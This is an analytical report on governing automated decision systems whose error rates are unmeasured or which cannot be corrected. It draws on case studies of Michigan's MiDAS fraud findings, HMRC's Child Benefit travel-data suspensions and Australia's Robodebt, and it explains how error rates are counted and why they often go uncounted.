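# Governing automated decision systems that have unmeasured error rates and no correction mechanism

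## What does it mean for a system to have an unmeasured error rate and no means of correction?

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or a case, or largely settles the decision before a human approves it. Benefit agencies use these systems to choose which claims to check for fraud, banks use them to grant or refuse loans, and hospitals use them to prioritize care. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), 41 US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, five times the number in 2023, though clearer reporting rules probably explain some of the growth. The agencies classed 445 of these uses as high-impact.

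Automated decision systems make mistakes, as officials do, but the harder problem is noticing and correcting them. Josh Kroll warns in Brookings' *Why AI is just automation* that wrong outcomes "can go unnoticed or be difficult to correct even when observed". These are separate defects, because an organisation may not know how often its system is wrong and, whether or not it knows, may have no working way to correct the mistakes.

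### Which systems count

Legal and academic definitions differ on how much the software has to contribute to a decision. Canada's federal rules are broad. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system is in scope if it shows an officer a score or summary, even if the officer makes the final decision. The directive covers hand-written rules as well as machine learning, but not software that merely applies a criterion fixed in law, such as a minimum age of 18. A definition quoted in *Trustworthy human-centric based Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2024) is broader still. It covers any tool or formula that uses computation to analyse or assist government decisions, which, read literally, includes a spreadsheet. Colorado's new statute, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is narrower. Its main duties apply only to technology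 that materially influences a consequential decision about an individual, according to Mondaq's *Colorado enacts new ADMT law replacing Colorado AI Act*.

The threshold matters because a human signature can remove a system from scrutiny. In 2024 the American rules covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome; in 2025 they covered only AI that served as the principal basis for one. Among the uses listed in both years' inventories, Brookings found 32 that had lost their high-risk label, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 changes by saying that the output was not the principal basis for a decision. British data-protection law has a special category for "solely automated" decisions, and the regulator, the ICO (2026), reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.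 An officer who signs hundreds of recommendations a day may change almost none of them, so a test of whether the software largely determines the outcome covers more of the systems that matter than a test of whether it decides alone.

### Errors and their denominators

Identifying a wrong decision requires knowing the ground truth, the correct answer for that case. A false positive occurs when the system acts when it should not, such as by flagging an honest claimant for fraud. A false negative occurs when the system does not act when it should.

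Suppose that 100,000 people claim a benefit and 2% of them are ineligible. A system that screens them all flags 80% of the ineligible claimants and wrongly flags 5% of the eligible ones.

| | Ineligible | Eligible | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The system gets 5,300 of 100,000 decisions wrong, so its supplier can truthfully advertise an accuracy of about 95%. An honest claimant faces a 5% chance of a false accusation. An investigator who opens the 6,500 flagged files finds that 4,900 of them concern people who did nothing wrong, which makes the wrong-flag share 75%. All of these figures describe the same system, and each could be reported as "the error rate". Accuracy is an especially poor guide when the system is looking for something rare. Software that flagged nobody would be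 98% accurate here.

The wrong-flag share also depends on the people screened. Write *p* for the proportion who are ineligible, *s* for the proportion of them that the system catches, and *f* for the proportion of eligible people it flags. Then

wrong-flag share = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *sp*].

The result is 75% when *p* is 2%, but it falls to 20% when *p* rises to 20%, even though the software is unchanged. A trial on claimants who already look suspicious can therefore make a system look better than it will when it later screens everyone.

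Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses an algorithm to mark housing-benefit claims as high risk. In the pilot, two thirds of the marked claims were being paid the wrong amount. After three years of real use, the figure was one third, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), which rests on data that the privacy campaign group obtained from the department. The share of marked claims that were flagged wrongly had therefore doubled, from one third to two thirds. This could have happened because a smaller proportion of the screened claims were wrongly paid, or because the model had become worse at telling claims apart. The two figures alone are not enough to determine which. It is also unclear how many wrongly paid claims the algorithm missed, because false positives are the only algorithm errors that a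 review of marked claims can find.

### Measured, private, unmeasured, unmeasurable

An agency can measure an error rate, or hold the data needed to measure it, without publishing it. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions held the review results needed to calculate the error rate of its housing-benefit algorithm. But The Guardian reported that the public learned only after a freedom of information request that the algorithm had wrongly sent more than 200,000 people into investigations, at a cost of about £4.4 million. Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* argues, about another of the department's algorithms, that there can be no evaluation without transparency. An agency can evaluate a system in secret, but then nobody else can check the evaluation or act on it.

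An error rate is unmeasured when nobody has counted the errors, which appears to be common. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* (2024) surveyed 70 government organisations and found that for 35% of the AI systems in use (42 of 120, according to NL Times, 2024), the organisations did not know whether the system met expectations. The share without a counted error rate may well be higher, because the organisations reported on themselves and could judge that a system met expectations without counting its errors. About two thirds of the surveyed systems served internal processes and had no direct effect on citizens or businesses, which makes the finding less alarming. In the United States, more than 85% of the high-impact uses deployed in 2025 lacked some of the required information about testing, monitoring, appeals or similar safeguards,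 by Brookings' count. Errors may have been measured in some of these cases but not documented, and an outsider cannot tell which.

An error rate is unmeasurable if no feasible count could establish it. This can happen when people disagree about which decisions were correct. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), a study of child welfare, points out that a family's life can stabilise and destabilise several times, which makes it hard to define a successful intervention. If experts cannot agree on which children were wrongly removed, they cannot calculate the error rate for removals.

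Symons and Horner make a broader argument in *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents*, that nobody can characterise the distribution of errors in any but the smallest programs. A program with 1,000 lines and one two-way branch every ten lines has 2^100 possible paths, or about 10^30, and testing them all at one per second would take about 10^13 times the age of the universe. In their view, statistical sampling doesn't solve the problem, because a sample might miss the part of the program that contains the unusual errors.

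This argument is persuasive about software faults in general but much less so about decisions already made. An agency that wants to know how many of last year's 100,000 decisions were wrong can re-examine a random sample of them. Random sampling makes the estimate sound whatever pattern the faults follow, provided the reviewers can recognise a right answer. The sample may miss a rare fault, but it still limits how common such faults can plausibly have been. It provides no such limit for inputs the system has never received. Most unmeasured error rates in benefits or lending are therefore probably measurable, and the disputed cases are mainly those where the right answer is in doubt.

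### Reversing, changing and shutting down

Correction can mean three things: reversing a decision, which corrects one person's case; changing the system, which alters how it treats later cases; or shutting it down, which ends or suspends its power to decide and transfers its cases elsewhere. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar range of powers for a human overseer, who may intervene while the system runs, reverse faulty decisions or adjust its parameters.

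A system may have an appeals process but no other means of correction. If the agency has no access to the supplier's code and no right to suspend the contract, its appeals office can reverse individual decisions while the software continues to produce more like them. An agency can also fix its model without ever reopening the refusals made before the fix.

The Stanford hospital system came close to the first pattern when it rationed its early doses of COVID-19 vaccine. Its formula gave heavy weight to the risk of death after infection and little to the risk of catching the disease, so it favoured senior staff over the younger doctors and nurses on the wards. Only five of about 1,300 residents, the doctors still in training, were in the first group. The error was obvious, and people raised it with the team in charge. According to Kroll, the team responded to this fault in the weighting by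 adding two residents, while hundreds of senior staff who were working from home kept their places.

Shutting down a system requires a fallback procedure for handling cases while it is off. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, civil servants had to do more of the work by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). An agency that has dismissed the staff who once did the job may have little practical ability to stop the system, even if it has the legal power to do so.

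### The control loop

A thermostat reads the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and then reads again. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) calls the parts of this control loop sensing, decision-making and intervention. The paper traces the loop through cybernetics and management theory, where an older version has a detector that measures, an assessor that compares the measurement with a standard, an effector that changes behaviour, and a network that carries information between them. For a decision system, the loop consists of observing how the system performs, comparing the result with a standard, and acting on the difference.

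When a system's error rate is unmeasured, the agency has nothing to compare against a standard, so any action it takes is a guess. Without a means of correction, the agency can't change how the system runs, even if it has an exact count of the errors and a clear standard.

Correction also requires a standard for how much error is acceptable. Some of the Dutch organisations could not tell whether their systems worked, partly because they had set no goals in advance. Counting errors does not supply that standard, because choosing an acceptable error rate is a value judgement, as *How to account for automated decision systems in the public domain?* points out. A legislature might accept the 4,900 wrong flags in the example above if a flag leads to a polite letter, but not if it stops someone's payments.

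As *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) stresses, information must also arrive while intervention can still change the outcome; after that, people may keep formal authority, but they have lost practical control. If a system wrongly cuts off people's income, an annual audit finds the error long after their rent was due. An error rate measured at launch also becomes outdated as the world, the data or the law changes, which statisticians call drift.

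Finally, correction requires acting in response to what is observed about a system. Dutch government bodies were able to switch systems off, and had terminated 141 AI systems by the time of the 2024 survey. But the organisations reported that 82 of those systems had performed as expected or better, and some were ended because the organisations lacked the capacity to develop them further. The decision to terminate a system therefore had little connection to its performance.

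### The four combinations, and what "governed" means

Measuring a system's errors and being able to correct the system are independent, so there are four possible combinations. The examples in the top row of the table are invented, and those in the bottom row are real.

| | Someone can change or stop the system | No one has a working way to change or stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors measured | A bank re-examines a random sample of its refused loans each quarter and can move the cut-off. | An agency knows its wrong-flag share, but its contract gives it no right to alter or suspend the supplier's software. |
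| Errors unmeasured | A Dutch ministry can switch its system off but does not know whether the system meets expectations. | Michigan let software accuse unemployment claimants of fraud for about two years before anybody counted the wrong accusations. |

A system is governed if someone with authority can find out how it performs and can change or stop it in response. This definition combines two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer, "epistemic access" (knowing enough about the situation) and "causal power" (being able to make a difference to it). They also require self-control and fitting intentions, which matter in practice, as do the everyday obstacles listed in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), including missing permissions, missing skills and the drawbacks of delay. Rosenbacke and colleagues treat a power to stop a system as an unverified claim until someone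 has used or tested it.

"Can find out" is a deliberately modest requirement. An official who has no error rate today still governs the system if they can order a sample of decisions and have the answer in time to use it. An official who receives monthly statistics but may only forward them does not govern it. The error rate also doesn't have to be low. A system that is often wrong is still governed if those responsible know this and have chosen to accept it. It is also possible for an ungoverned system to be right nearly every time by luck.

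*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) instead defines "governability" as a property of the software itself, namely how reliably it detects its own errors. Seck tested his own design and two standard ways of prompting a language model on 11 appeals against refusals to authorise medical treatment. The standard methods each made five or six "silent errors", wrong determinations that were not flagged for human review, while his design made none. Eleven cases are very few, but the aim is useful because a person can act on the doubtful cases that software refers to them. Someone outside the system must still measure how often it is wrong in the cases it does not refer.

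## What did the error rates turn out to be when somebody counted?

Michigan's unemployment agency and Britain's tax authority both used automated checks to flag tens of thousands of people as possibly claiming benefits they were not owed, and both later reviewed the cases. Michigan reversed about 70% of the fraud findings it re-examined. In Britain, about 61% of the families whose Child Benefit stopped turned out to be entitled to it. Both figures measure how often flags were wrong, so they don't show how much fraud the systems missed. Both also changed substantially between the first and last published counts.

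### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan began using the $47 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find people who had drawn unemployment benefits while hiding earnings or other facts that affected their claims. Until August 2015 the software could issue a finding of fraud without staff reviewing the case. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a reprint of a 2017 Detroit Free Press investigation, the state charged quadruple penalties, the highest in the country, and collected them by taking wages and tax refunds. Some of the accused also faced criminal charges.

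Much of the evidence came from spreading a quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. The agency did this because employers reported wages by the quarter, while a claimant's right to benefits depends on what they earned in a particular week. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job and truthfully reports no earnings for the other eight. The average is $500 a week, so the claimant appears to have hidden $500 in each of those eight weeks. The method fails for people whose work stops partway through a quarter, the same people unemployment insurance exists to help.

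The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that averaging caused 72% of the reversals among cases with some staff involvement that the agency had reviewed by May 2017. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging by then.

MiDAS also lacked records that claimants had sent in. The Free Press found signs that the agency had lost or corrupted data while moving it from a 30-year-old mainframe. Faxed forms were scanned into a separate filing system that MiDAS could not read, and in January 2015 a judge reversed a fraud finding against a man whose form was stored there. In another case, the agency kept paying a claimant who had forgotten to register for work, then accused him of fraud. The judge in that case observed that failing to register does not improve a person's chance of getting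 benefits.

Judges hearing appeals had noticed the problem by spring 2014. That April, one of them threw out a fraud finding after the agency's representative conceded that there was no fraud. The judge blamed the finding on "a glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system". The agency let the software keep issuing findings for about another 15 months. Jennifer Lord, a lawyer for some of the accused, argues that it should have stopped in April 2014. A few rulings can't establish an error rate, but these were reason enough to start counting errors because they identified mechanical faults that were bound to recur in other people's cases.

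### Why 93% is not the final figure

The best-known figure for MiDAS comes from an unfinished review. In 2016 the agency re-examined a first batch of 22,427 findings that the software had made alone, and 93% of them were wrong. Michigan Public's *State review* reported the result that December and noted that it covered only some of the 53,633 cases the state then had on record. Government Technology's headline presented the 93% as the error rate of the whole system.

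The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished reviewing its fraud determination cases in August 2017. The first two rows below show the final figures from the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The totals and the approximate numbers of reversals are calculated from those figures.

| Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Reversals (approx.) |
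|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | 44,100 |

The review left out another 4,955 cases that had already gone through an appeal.

If the 2016 batch belongs entirely to the top row, the agency must have reversed only about 75% of the other 17,768 automated findings to reach 85% overall. The first batch therefore had a higher reversal rate than the other fully automated cases. It was not a random sample, so there was no good reason to apply its 93% rate to the whole system. The true figure of 70% is still dreadful, but quoting 93% for all MiDAS findings overstates the share of reversals by 23 percentage points.

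The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, claimants had received money they were not owed but had not intended to cheat. The software had often correctly identified problems with payments but wrongly classified them as fraud. Claimants had to repay an honest overpayment, whereas a fraud finding brought the quadruple penalty. The state had to refund more than $20.8 million.

Some reversals show only that the agency could not prove its case. It dropped findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and employers often didn't. Some of those claimants may have been hiding earnings. These cases still belong in the error count, because accusing someone of fraud without evidence is a wrong decision, but the 70% is not the share of accused people who were proved innocent.

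The two groups contained different cases, and some investigators relied on the same averaged wages as the software, so the gap between 85% and 44% may not mean that investigators halved the errors. A later section discusses whether human review can be trusted to catch such mistakes.

### Flight records and Child Benefit

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants generally have to live in the UK, but a family that claims for a newborn may have no further contact with HMRC until the child turns 16, so payments can continue for years after a family emigrates. In 2021 HMRC began talking to the Home Office, the interior ministry, about using travel records to find such families. *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog,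 gives the fullest account of what followed.

HMRC ran a pilot from March to December 2024. It sent the Home Office the details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants, and the Home Office sent back 4,262 who, according to airline data, had been abroad for at least 12 weeks. Both departments knew that the data covered intended journeys, so a passenger who cancelled at the last moment could appear to have left the country. HMRC's staff therefore checked payroll tax records and removed 527 people who still seemed to have a job in the UK. They removed another 79 for other reasons, such as an enquiry already under way. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove where they lived.

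HMRC judged 61% of the suspended families ineligible. The other 1,411 families (39%) were eligible and had been wrongly flagged, losing their payments for a time. Because the original 200,000 claimants were a random sample, the pilot also shows that the process wrongly suspended about 0.7% of all claimants, a figure few fraud systems can provide. HMRC compared the 61% with its other Child Benefit enquiries, about half of which find fraud or error, and considered the pilot a success.

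Even the pilot's result had changed over time. In November 2025 HMRC was still telling Parliament that nearly three quarters of the pilot's enquiries had found non-compliance, according to Beyond the Vote's summary of the letter, *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). But The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reported that about 14% of the pilot's "ineligible" decisions were later overturned on appeal. Those reversals would explain most of the drop to 61%.

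### What changed between the pilot and the rollout

When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it was no longer using the process it had tested. At a workshop that May, staff had moved the employment check from the start of the process to the end. The experienced compliance officers meant to do the work were not yet available, and HMRC thought the check too difficult for the temporary staff who replaced them. HMRC's internal auditors later found that the people who made this decision were not senior enough to make it and had done no formal risk assessment. In an answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*, a minister instead described the check as "inadvertently omitted".

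In another change that nobody had decided on, the Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. HMRC found out only after the rollout had begun, because about the same proportion of claimants matched as before. The longer period brought in old absences, some from before the child in question was born.

HMRC also sent a longer letter to people who had travelled to the European Economic Area. The letter had 14 pages and 73 questions, and HMRC had not tested it. By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that they included a woman whose child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate and another who missed her trip because she was in intensive care with sepsis.

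Northern Ireland had the highest share of wrong flags. Of the 826 claimants HMRC investigated there, 744 (90%) were eligible. A family could fly out from Belfast, come home through Dublin and cross the land border by car, leaving no record of a return. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, suggested to MPs that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, perhaps too few for the problem to show. That is not very convincing, because if anything like 90% of 140 cases had been wrong, a separate tally for Northern Ireland would have made it obvious. However, the pilot's employment check and shorter search period may have hidden some of the problem.

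HMRC maintains that this was not automated decision-making. It told the National Audit Office that staff, following guidance, decided to open each enquiry and suspend each payment, and that they weighed the claimant's evidence before ending anyone's entitlement. This argument has some force for the final decisions, where staff had documents and phone calls to consider, but less for the suspensions. The remaining initial checks removed only 5% of the 40,537 matches that the Home Office supplied for the rollout, and HMRC suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. A match in the travel data therefore largely determined whether HMRC suspended a family's payments, so the suspensions fall within this report's definition of an automated decision.

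### The warning signs and the halt

HMRC had no direct measure of how claimants were faring, but it counted their calls. These rose from 132 in the week beginning 15 September to 1,131 two weeks later and 2,156 in the week of 13 October. HMRC had expected more calls as it opened more cases, and complaints about Child Benefit enquiries in general had not increased. But calls grew faster than cases, and HMRC went from handling about four calls for every 100 open enquiries in mid-September to 12 or more by October.

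By mid-October HMRC knew it had to act, because MPs and journalists were also raising cases. Yet it opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week. It stopped opening new ones at the end of the month.

HMRC then trained its temporary staff to carry out a simplified employment check, and by mid-November it had restored 5,327 payments automatically. It let other claimants confirm by telephone, without documents, that they still lived in the UK. It apologised, gave people four more weeks to respond and offered compensation to those who could show loss or distress. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation. HMRC estimated that the scheme had saved £60 million.

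### How the count moved from 8% to 41%

In September 2026 HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), sent Parliament's Treasury Committee a month-by-month table of outcomes. These are some of its rows.

| End of | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open | Ineligible, as share of closed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 | 19% |
| November | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 8% |
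| December | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 5,700 | 27% |
| February | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 | 41% |
| July (27th) | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 | 39% |

All the rows describe the same group of suspended families. The percentage moved because eligible and ineligible cases closed at different speeds. Families still living in Britain had good reason to reply at once to get their money back, and many didn't have to reply because HMRC restored their payments after the employment check. Families that had emigrated had little evidence to send, and HMRC could close their cases only after the deadline, which it had just extended. By the end of December, HMRC had completed 93% of the enquiries that would end in the claimant's favour, but only 10% of those that would end against the claimant.

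HMRC then closed about 8,600 cases as ineligible and only 900 as eligible during January and February, so December's 8% was a very poor estimate of the final result. In December, 1,000 of the 23,800 cases had been found ineligible and 10,000 were still open, so the final ineligible share had to lie between 4% (1,000/23,800) and 46% (11,000/23,800). MPs could have seen from a range that wide that it was too early to judge.

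Instead they got a single set of figures, which were both early and inaccurate. According to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Marks told MPs in January that 17,048 claimants, or 71%, were eligible and 1,109 were not. The committee's chair remarked that only 5% of the claims had been fraudulent. Marks replied that the share would probably settle between 30% and 50%, and it did. But HMRC later cut the number of claimants confirmed as eligible by the end of December from 17,048 to about 12,800. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of HMRC's March letter, attributes the revision to recording errors, including cases that HMRC had screened but never opened. The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC’s anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* (2026), the web page for a parliamentary inquiry, still uses the old figure,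 reporting that HMRC restored payments in over 70% of the cases.

The final figure of 39% ineligible depends on what HMRC assumed about people who never replied. In January there were about 5,600 of them, and Marks said HMRC deemed them to have left the country. Most of them probably had, but letters get lost, and someone who is ill or afraid of officials may not answer a letter that asks for bank statements and medical records. If one in ten of the 8,600 cases closed against the claimant in January and February concerned an eligible family, the ineligible share would fall from 39% to about 36%. Reconsiderations have already changed a few hundred cases from ineligible to eligible, and HMRC expects the remaining ones to lower the figure by about one percentage point at most.

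The count may also be wrong in the other direction. The National Audit Office thinks telephone confirmation probably made it easier for people to pass as eligible, and HMRC concedes that its simplified employment check favoured the claimant. So 39% is HMRC's best count under its own rules of evidence, and the true figure could be a few points higher or lower.

### How much the missing check explains, and the restart

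HMRC's apologies centred on the employment check, but the National Audit Office's figures suggest that its removal explains well under half of the wrongful suspensions. The figures cover 14,156 people in the rollout whom HMRC had either confirmed as eligible or cleared through the employment check. The simplified check HMRC eventually ran cleared 5,327 of them. The other 8,829 would have lost their payments even if HMRC had run that check at the start, and they make up nearly half of the 18,467 cases that would have remained. The more thorough check used in the pilot might have cleared a different number, but restoring the check alone would not have fixed the scheme.

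HMRC changed much more than that when it restarted the scheme in March 2026. It now checks employment first and gives people at least a month to respond before suspending anything. The Home Office data covers ferries and the Channel Tunnel as well as flights, and HMRC leaves out claimants from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland. At first HMRC opened at most 50 cases a week, and a separate team checked every one. It raised the limit to 100 in late April and had returned the scheme to normal operation by September.

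Marks reported that almost half of the 650 or so restarted cases closed by 27 July were ineligible, and he cited this as a sign of improvement over the 39% from the first rollout. The comparison is premature for the same reason December's 8% was. HMRC had opened almost 4,100 cases by 27 July and five sixths of them were unfinished, so the final ineligible share could still be anything from about 8% to about 92%. If eligible people answer first, as they did before, the share will rise.

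The more certain improvement is that a wrong flag now does less harm. An eligible family gets a letter and a month to answer it, whereas before it lost its income on the day the enquiry began. HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million it had forecast. To make up some of the difference, it proposes to go back to searching a longer period of travel history, this time excluding absences from before the award began.

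### Michigan and Britain compared

Michigan took nearly four years from the launch of MiDAS to produce a full count of errors, while HMRC had a nearly complete count within seven months of its rollout, mostly because the two handled flagged cases differently. HMRC's suspension began an enquiry, so almost every case ended with an answer that someone could count. A MiDAS finding closed the case unless the claimant appealed, so Michigan could learn how often the findings were wrong only by having staff review the files again.

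HMRC also stopped much faster than Michigan, within weeks of the surge in calls. This was partly because when regular payments are suddenly cut off, thousands of people notice at about the same time and call. Michigan's accusations reached people one by one, sometimes over claims from as far back as 2007.

The British case is in one respect more troubling than Michigan's. Michigan did not know how often its software was wrong, whereas HMRC had measured its wrong-flag share in a proper pilot, and a cross-government board had recommended the wider rollout based on the results. The National Audit Office's like-for-like comparison, which also counts people removed by the employment check, puts the share of matches that proved ineligible at 54% in the pilot and 38% in the rollout. Staff had changed the process in between, and no rule required them to tell the board. An error rate applies to a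 particular version of a system, including the people and checks around the software, and is no longer valid when any of them changes.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used much the same arithmetic as MiDAS. The government took a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the two differed and the recipient could not explain why, the government demanded repayment.

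The law, however, required the government to work from what people had actually earned in each fortnight, which an average does not establish. A debt based only on averaging was unlawful even if the amount was right, so measuring the accuracy of the amounts would not have made the scheme lawful. Federal Court judge Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people, when he approved a first class-action settlement in 2021. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concluded in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

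An agency that counts errors by checking decisions against its own rules will miss this kind of fault, because every decision that follows the rules looks correct. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework later failed in a related way, cutting off some jobseekers' payments after the law behind it had changed.

### Scandals are a selected sample

People investigated MiDAS and the Child Benefit scheme because they already had grounds to think that something was wrong, so none of these figures is the typical error rate of an automated decision system. In Michigan, the first batch of MiDAS decisions reviewed had an error rate of 93%, and Sander Levin, a member of Congress, used that number to demand a review of everything else. If the rate had been 5%, there would have been much less pressure for a full count, and MiDAS would probably not appear in reports like this one.

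Scandals also tend to involve errors that victims can see. A parent wrongly recorded as having emigrated knows that she hasn't, but someone wrongly refused a loan by a bank's software may never learn of the mistake, and nobody complains about a fraud that the software overlooked. A collection of scandals will therefore overstate how often systems fail badly and leave out whole classes of failure.

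There is a little evidence from outside the scandals. HMRC finds nothing wrong in about half of its other Child Benefit enquiries, and found nothing wrong in about 60% of its earlier tax credit enquiries. After three years of use, two thirds of the flags from the British housing-benefit algorithm described earlier were wrong. So a fraud check that is wrong about half the people it picks out may be fairly ordinary, at least in British benefits administration, and the Child Benefit rollout, at 61%, stood out less for its error rate than for stopping people's money before asking them anything. But these are only a few systems, all looking for something rare, from departments that happened to keep count, and they don't show how often software is wrong about loans or medical care.

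## Why do error rates go unmeasured?

Michigan and HMRC could count their wrong flags because staff could reopen a file and ask the person flagged for the missing facts. Some organisations can't do this because the facts they need never exist. Many others could but have had little reason to.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

When a bank refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. It can use its records of defaults to count the loans it should have refused, but not the ones it should have approved. In 2017, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem, in which past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded.

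Bail decisions have the same problem, as Liu, Raji and colleagues explain in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). A defendant held in jail until trial can't miss the court date and has little opportunity to commit a new crime, so the court never finds out whether it needed to hold them.

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 applications and approves 7,000, and 5% of the approved borrowers default. That makes 350 wrong approvals. If *r* is the share of the 3,000 refused applicants who would have repaid, then

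error rate = (350 + 3,000*r*) / 10,000.

The lender knows everything in this formula except *r*, which could be anything from 0 to 1, so the error rate is between 3.5% and 33.5%. HMRC faced a similarly wide range in December 2025, but its range narrowed as cases closed. Waiting will not narrow the lender's range, because the people it refused have no loan to repay. A lender can narrow it by approving a few applicants it would normally refuse, as a later section explains.

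Testing lending software on past borrowers doesn't reliably show how often it errs, because those borrowers have already passed a screening and so differ from applicants as a whole. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresent how accurate and fair a lending algorithm is for all applicants.

Even if the lender knew *r*, it would have to decide what counts as a mistake. A bank that loses money when more than one borrower in ten defaults may sensibly refuse a group in which only eight in ten would repay. The error rate for these refusals would be high if the bank counted every refused applicant who would have repaid, but it could be close to zero if the bank counted only refusals that were unreasonable given what it knew at the time.

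### Missing or disputed right answers

Organisations often measure a system against a proxy, a recorded outcome that stands in for the one they care about. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used American algorithm that selected patients for extra care. An early evaluation used the cost of each patient's care as a proxy for illness, and by that measure the algorithm seemed to work equally well for Black and white patients. But Black patients had lower costs than white patients with similar needs, because they faced more barriers to care. In 2019 researchers checked the algorithm against more direct measures of health and found large racial disparities.

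Arrests are an imperfect measure of crime, but there may be no better one. Some people commit crimes and are never caught, and heavily policed neighbourhoods produce more arrests for the same behaviour. California's prison service scores prisoners on how likely they are to be arrested for a felony within three years of release, according to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026). Comparing the scores with arrest records would show how well the tool predicts arrests, but there is no complete record of crimes to check them against.

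Sometimes "accuracy" means only that the software follows its instructions. The same prison service uses a tool that recommends penalties for breaking parole. Its accuracy tests confirm that a given charge and risk score produce the response the rules prescribe. Such tests can catch programming mistakes, but Robodebt would have passed them, because its software did the averaging it was programmed to do.

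When software flags an essay as AI-written, the student knows who wrote it, but the university often has no way to find out. California State University uses a detector made by Turnitin. According to the detector's inventory entry, outside studies have found false positives, especially for formulaic essays and for people who are not native English speakers, but the entry gives no rate for the university's own students. The university could run the detector on essays written under supervision to learn how often it flags honest work. That still wouldn't show what share of last term's flags were wrong, because that share also depends on how many students cheated.

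### The cost of looking again

Agencies often buy software because they can't afford to have people do the work, and carefully checking the software's decisions would require people to do that same work. In the California inventory, the state university calls manual detection of AI writing "not scalable". The cannabis regulator is developing a tool to spot packaging that might appeal to children, and says it lacks the staff to review every package.

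These are good reasons not to check every case, but weak reasons not to check a sample. The cannabis regulator, for example, compared its tool with human inspectors on hundreds of images, though it reported only "very comparable results" and gave no figure. A random sample of about 400 decisions is enough to estimate an error rate to within five percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level, whether the agency made 20,000 decisions or two million. Checking that sample at two hours a case would take one person about five months.

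Some error rates cost much more to measure, because rare errors require larger samples and a disputed medical or child-welfare case may need several experts. Measurement can also burden the people sampled, since an honest claimant may have to prove everything again. Liu and colleagues warn that gathering more data about people in the criminal justice or child welfare systems raises privacy and consent problems.

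### Figures that count savings and speed

Managers may receive many figures about a system, none of which measure errors. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), the state's first inventory, listed the benefits of automated decision systems as higher productivity, capacity to handle more work, faster decisions, insights from data and prediction. It mentioned accuracy problems as a risk but included no error rates to weigh against the benefits.

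California State University's entry for Proctorio in the second inventory is a clearer example. Proctorio monitors students during online exams and flags possible cheating. Under "research on use", the university reports benefits unrelated to how often Proctorio flags honest students. It says that online proctoring saves students travel, works on slow internet connections and fits into existing teaching software, and that students generally like it.

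Savings figures can mislead, because wrong decisions can increase them. Stopping an eligible person's benefit saves as much money as stopping an ineligible person's, at least until someone restores the payments. Before Michigan reviewed its fraud findings, the money it later had to refund would have looked like money recovered from fraud. An agency judged on its savings has little reason to pay for a count of its errors, which will probably reduce those savings.

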